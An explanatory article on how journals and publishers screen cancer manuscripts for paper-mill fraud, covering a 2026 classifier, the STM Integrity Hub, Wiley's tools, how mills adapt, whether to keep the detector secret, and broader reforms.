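1. On submission, software checks the email addresses, author identifiers, references, text and images, and looks for signs of coordination with other submissions.
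2. During peer review, staff look for patterns that suggest somebody is manipulating the reviews.
3. After an editor decides to accept the paper, but before the authors hear, staff check that the reviews had substance and look at what changed during revision.
4. After publication, staff follow up concerns from readers, universities, other publishers and PubPeer.

The 2026 classifier works at the first check because it needs only a title and abstract. Later checks can catch problems introduced after submission. For example, a mill could submit a manuscript with sensible references, then add citations to its earlier products during revision.

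Editorial staff decide what to do with the manuscript. Hylke Koers of STM Solutions, the association's technology arm, told the science writer Nina Notman that they can reject it, investigate it further or send it to peer review. Some systems show a separate traffic-light rating for each check, while others combine the results into one score. A combined score is quicker to read, but separate results let an editor see whether the suspicion comes from a copied image or only from the style of the abstract.

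Briefly's *Low quality papers are flooding the cancer literature*, a summary of *Nature*'s 2025 coverage of the classifier, notes that human specialists need a lot of time to investigate and often can't prove that a mill was involved. An editor may therefore be left with a manuscript that looks suspicious but has no proven fault.

One publisher in the STM report avoided this problem by setting standards for validating results from public datasets. It had received a surge of weak papers based on such data and suspected integrity breaches in some of the papers. It then began rejecting papers that didn't meet the standards, without sending them to peer review. Editors can do this without working out who wrote a paper. A cancer journal could similarly require original image files and proof of cell-line identity for every single-gene study, though honest laboratories would have to do the extra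 work too.

### The pilot at three journals

In January 2026, Scancar and colleagues reported that three journals from an unnamed major publisher had built the 2026 classifier into their submission systems to screen cancer manuscripts before peer review. Staff treat a flag as a reason to look more closely, and they also use several other tools. They reject a manuscript only after "serious integrity findings", not on the score alone. They don't tell authors about a flag, because mills could use that information to adapt their templates.

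The team collected no data during the pilot, and nobody appears to have published results from it since. The pilot therefore shows that a journal can fit the classifier into its submission system, but not how well the classifier works there.

The validation results give a rough idea of the workload. If mills wrote 100 of 1,000 cancer manuscripts, the classifier would flag 95 to 126 of the 1,000, depending on which validation's error rates applied. If each investigation took three hours, a hypothetical figure, one person would need more than nine working weeks to investigate 126 flags.

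A useful pilot would record how many manuscripts the classifier flagged and what investigators found in each. Investigators would also need to examine a random sample of unflagged manuscripts to estimate how many mill papers the classifier had missed. They would review both groups without knowing which manuscripts had been flagged.

The rule against rejecting a manuscript on its score alone may protect honest authors less than it seems to. Journals turn down many sound papers because they find them dull or too narrow. An editor who has seen a flag might judge a borderline paper more harshly without citing the flag, and the author would have no chance to answer the suspicion. Most of the authors affected would be Chinese, since the classifier flags 36% of their published cancer papers. The publisher could test for this bias by comparing the rejection rates of flagged manuscripts that investigators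 had cleared and similar manuscripts that were never flagged.

Human control also depends on honest editors. Full Fact's *Paper Mills* describes mills that pay editors to place articles in their journals, and a dishonest editor could dismiss the flags. Some publishers now have central integrity teams that look for patterns across journals, which makes such misconduct harder to hide.

### Publishers' shared and in-house tools

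The largest shared system is the STM Integrity Hub, which began in 2022. According to STM (2025), it combines 15 independent tools, and more than 35 publishers have built it into their editorial work. It screened over 20,000 submissions a month in May 2024, according to The Scholarly Kitchen's *The Research Integrity Hub Connecting the Dots in a Dynamic Landscape* (2024), and about 125,000 a month by September 2025. Times Higher Education's *'Unseen' efforts to catch paper mill outputs bear fruit* (2026) gave the same monthly figure in January.

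Wiley, which owned Hindawi, built its own detection service. The Publication Plan's *The paper mill problem* lists its six checks: similarity to known mill papers, tortured phrases, unusual publishing behaviour, the researchers' identities, possible misuse of generative AI, and whether the manuscript suits the journal. The first is the closest to what the 2026 classifier does. Wiley tested the service on more than 270 of its journals, then in March 2024 announced a further trial with the publishers Sage and IEEE, according to NISO's *Wiley Announces Pilot AI Powered Papermill Detection Service* (2024).

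| System | Scale | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Wiley's service, first pilot | More than 270 journals | Flagged 10–13% of manuscripts; the journals rejected 600–1,000 a month |
| STM Integrity Hub, 2025–2026 | About 125,000 manuscripts a month | About 1,000 a month intercepted as suspected mill papers (0.8%) |
| 2026 classifier, pilot | Three journals | None published |

Wiley's percentage in the table is the share of manuscripts that the software flagged, while the Hub's is the share that publishers stopped, so the table doesn't show that Wiley's service catches more than ten times as many fakes. Wiley's last check probably adds to its flags because many honest authors send a paper to an unsuitable journal. The publishers in the Hub can also choose which outside tools to switch on, so not every manuscript goes through all 15.

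The figures don't show what share of mill papers the Hub stops either. Leslie McIntosh of Digital Science cites an estimate that mills produce 2% of all journal submissions. At that rate, 125,000 manuscripts would include 2,500 from mills, and 1,000 interceptions would be 40% of them if all were correct. Plagiarism Today's *Paper Mills* cites a much higher average, 14%, from a report by STM and the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals. At 14%, that share would be about 6%. Some publishers also catch mill papers with their own tools, which these figures may leave out.

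The Hub screens about 1.5 million manuscripts a year. Journals and conferences published 5.7 million papers in 2024 and rejected many more, so the Hub covers at most about a quarter of submissions. The STM report acknowledges that only a "limited proportion" of the world's thousands of publishers take part. STM members qualify automatically, while other publishers must apply. All participants pay fees based on how many manuscripts they receive.

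In-house systems fill part of the gap. One large publisher told the STM interviewers that its new tool had screened more than two million submissions in eight or nine months, a faster rate than the Hub's. Wiley's submission system, Research Exchange, now serves more than 1,500 journals, according to Research Information's *Wiley adds AI image fraud detection to Research Exchange*. Information Today Europe's *Wiley strengthens its research integrity efforts for images* reports that the system had over 25 integrity checks before Wiley added Imagetwin, which compares a manuscript's images with a database of more than 150 million.

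Staff numbers have grown as well. Chris Graf, research integrity director at Springer Nature, told Times Higher Education that his team had tripled in recent years to 55 people, and the STM report mentions publishers with teams of more than 100. Almost all of these figures come from publishers or companies that sell the tools. They are good evidence of how much screening publishers do, but they don't include error rates.

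### How mills and detectors adapt

A mill can learn from journals' decisions even if nobody explains them. Suppose journals reject 80% of flagged manuscripts and 40% of unflagged ones before peer review. A mill submits 100 manuscripts based on its old template, of which the detector flags 87%, and 100 written by a language model, of which it flags 20%. Journals would reject about 75 of the first set and 48 of the second. Chance would very rarely produce a gap that large, so the mill would know to keep using the language model.

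These rates are invented, but the example shows that hiding flags from authors slows mills down without stopping them. The mill would need scores of manuscripts and weeks of waiting to learn what it could have learned from a single warning message. The suspected AI rewrites that Hong received may have been such a test. They were easy to spot because each copied one paper, but Hong expects manuscripts assembled from pieces of several papers to be much harder to catch.

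Mills also send the same manuscript to several journals at once. If five journals each have a 60% chance of stopping a fake and their checks are independent, the chance that at least one lets it through is 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%. If all five used one shared detector that also had a 60% chance of stopping the fake and gave every journal the same result, the mill's chance of success would fall to 40%.

If publishers share a detector, a style of writing that gets past it at one journal will get past it at all of them. They can reduce this risk by each adding different checks to the shared ones, as many already do.

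The Hub can also check for duplicate manuscripts under consideration at different publishers, which an editor at one publisher could not otherwise see. Notman reports that publishers estimate about half of the duplicates come from mills. The other half presumably come from impatient authors who broke the rules, so a duplicate calls for a closer look but doesn't prove fraud. A mill could avoid the check by submitting to one journal at a time, but each sale would take longer. It could also have a language model reword each copy, but this would work only if the check relied on wording.

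Some mills may move to journals with weaker screening. The COPE and STM report found that suspected fakes made up about 2% of submissions at most journals, but that this share rose sharply once a journal had accepted some. A journal that stops the first few may therefore avoid many more. This gives each journal a strong reason to screen, but the total number of mill papers will fall less if the mills can publish elsewhere.

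Publishers can update their detection methods faster than the BMJ team can. The 2026 classifier is trained on retracted papers, and retractions often come more than a year after publication. A publisher can learn from manuscripts it has just investigated, including those it never published. At one publisher in the STM report, investigators pass their findings to the technology team, which uses them to build new checks. The three pilot journals could also have supplied the classifier's developers with recent examples if the pilot had collected data.

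If staff using this faster method investigate only what the current tools flag, the next version will get better at catching the same kinds of paper but will keep missing new kinds. Investigating a few randomly chosen unflagged manuscripts every month would help to prevent this.

### Whether to keep the model secret

Scancar and colleagues withhold the classifier and its code so that paper mills can't use them to practise evading detection. With a copy of the model, a mill could find the highest-scoring sentences in a draft, have a language model reword them, and repeat this until the paper fell below the threshold. The mill could automate this and do it without submitting anything to a journal.

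Notman found that other companies and publishers also keep the details of their tools private and regularly add new checks as mills change tactics.

Secrecy also prevents outsiders from testing how often the classifier flags ordinary Chinese research and how well it works on AI-written text, which are the two biggest doubts about it. They can check published papers against the team's list of flags, but they can't use that list to score a reworded abstract or a new manuscript. Editors in the pilot have to rely on the error rates the classifier's developers report.

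Keeping the classifier secret does not fully protect it. A mill with a capable programmer could build an imitation from the public training data and test its wording on that. The imitation would give somewhat different scores, but wording that lowered its scores would probably often lower the real classifier's too.

By contrast, the Problematic Paper Screener, the online tool that searches for tortured phrases, makes its findings public. By September 2025, its list contained more than 7,500 phrases, and journals had retracted over 3,000 papers at the request of its users, according to Notman. Openness works well here because a mill can't rewrite a paper that a journal has already published. But a mill can avoid the listed phrases in its next manuscript, so secrecy matters more for screening new submissions than for checking published papers.

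The case for keeping the model from the public is fairly strong, but the model still needs independent tests. The team could allow these by scoring texts for approved researchers without giving them the model. A few thousand texts would be enough to measure the false-positive rate for Chinese papers and the effect of AI rewording. Limiting each researcher's requests would make the service of little use to a mill that signed up under a false name.

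### Detection and its alternatives

Scancar and colleagues expect mills to "react and innovate", and accept that generative AI may make detection harder. They say the effort may become an arms race, but argue that doing nothing could let mills compromise whole journals and publishers, as happened at Hindawi. A detector can be worth using even if mills later learn to evade it, because it can still find old template papers, and mills must spend time and money whenever they change their methods. However, the danger of inaction is a reason to act against mills, not to prefer this particular tool, whose benefits must still outweigh the harm that its false flags may do.

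Candal-Pedreira and Ruano-Ravina welcome the classifier in their BMJ editorial, *AI for detecting paper mill papers* (2026), but much of their concern is with the system in which it would be used. They point out that mill papers are scattered across journals that usually examine them one at a time, that few people investigate papers after publication, and that some journals have little reason to admit a large problem. In the extracts that Pakenham-Walsh posted, they suggest displaying each journal's retraction counts and rates beside its impact figures. They also suggest marking retracted papers clearly on researchers' online profiles.

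Both measures would work equally well against human and AI writing, because they affect the reputations of journals and authors. But retraction counts could damage the reputations of the wrong journals. If two journals had each published 50 mill papers and only one retracted them, the journal that did so would look worse. Showing the number of unresolved complaints as well would reduce this problem. Profiles would also need to separate fraud from error, a distinction that STM's chief executive, Caroline Sutton, has urged for retractions in general. China has already taken steps to hold authors to account. After the Hindawi retractions, a government review required all university researchers there to declare their retracted papers, The Publication Plan reports.

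Reese Richardson, who led the 2025 study of paper-mill growth, would rather reduce the pressure to publish. He argues that a doctor who needs a paper for promotion still needs one after a journal rejects the manuscript, which the mill can send elsewhere. If hospitals stopped requiring papers from doctors who do no research, many of the mills' customers would have no reason to buy. Richardson's remark about "an unwinnable game" concerned AI-text detectors, not the 2026 classifier.

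Journals can't carry out this remedy, because employers and governments set the rules for promotion. Ivan Oransky, a co-founder of Retraction Watch, told Notman that fixing the system would take decades, if it is possible at all. He suggests that researchers post more work as preprints and send fewer papers for peer review, so that reviewers can give each one proper attention. He also says that publishers' business models reward them for publishing more and more articles, which may make some reluctant to help.

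McIntosh favours tracing authors' careers, funding and relationships. This should remain more effective against generative AI than checking wording, because a chatbot can write an abstract but can't give five strangers a believable history of working together. The approach is less suited to detecting a whole manuscript that a mill has sold to an established team, whose members really do work together.

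Nathaniel Gore of JMIR Publications, who is developing an identity-checking service, told Dominy that selling authorship is low-risk because "identity is easy to fabricate" and publishers don't share information. Verified identities would make it harder to invent reviewers and would have stopped the untraceable authors in Hong's cases. They would do less to stop the typical buyer in cancer research, a real doctor who wants the paper under their own name and would pass the check. But a verified record would make it easier to connect a suspicious paper with others by the same person.

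Most of these people emphasize different remedies but would not object to one another's. Richardson has written about paper mills with Byrne, one of the classifier's developers, and told Dominy that "awareness, tools, and institutional will are converging" for the first time. In a release from STM (2026), Graf says that publishers can't solve the problem alone and calls for reform of the evaluation systems that push people to publish. McIntosh and Gore both want checks on authors, which a journal could run alongside a text classifier.

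The disagreement is clearer over whether publishers can stay ahead of AI-assisted fraud. Graf hopes they can. He points to research "fingerprints" and to work with the makers of Western blot machines, which could help editors confirm that an image came from a real experiment. Shilpi Mehra of Cactus Communications, which sells screening software, told Notman that mills are "constantly keeping one step ahead of publishers".

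The number of manuscripts that publishers intercept doesn't show whether detection is keeping up, because it can rise when detection improves or when mills submit more. A better measure would be how many mill papers get accepted. Each year, publishers could check the original images, reagents and wording in a random sample of accepted cancer papers and report the share that fail. If that share fell while the checks stayed equally thorough, Graf would have good evidence that publishers were gaining on the mills.
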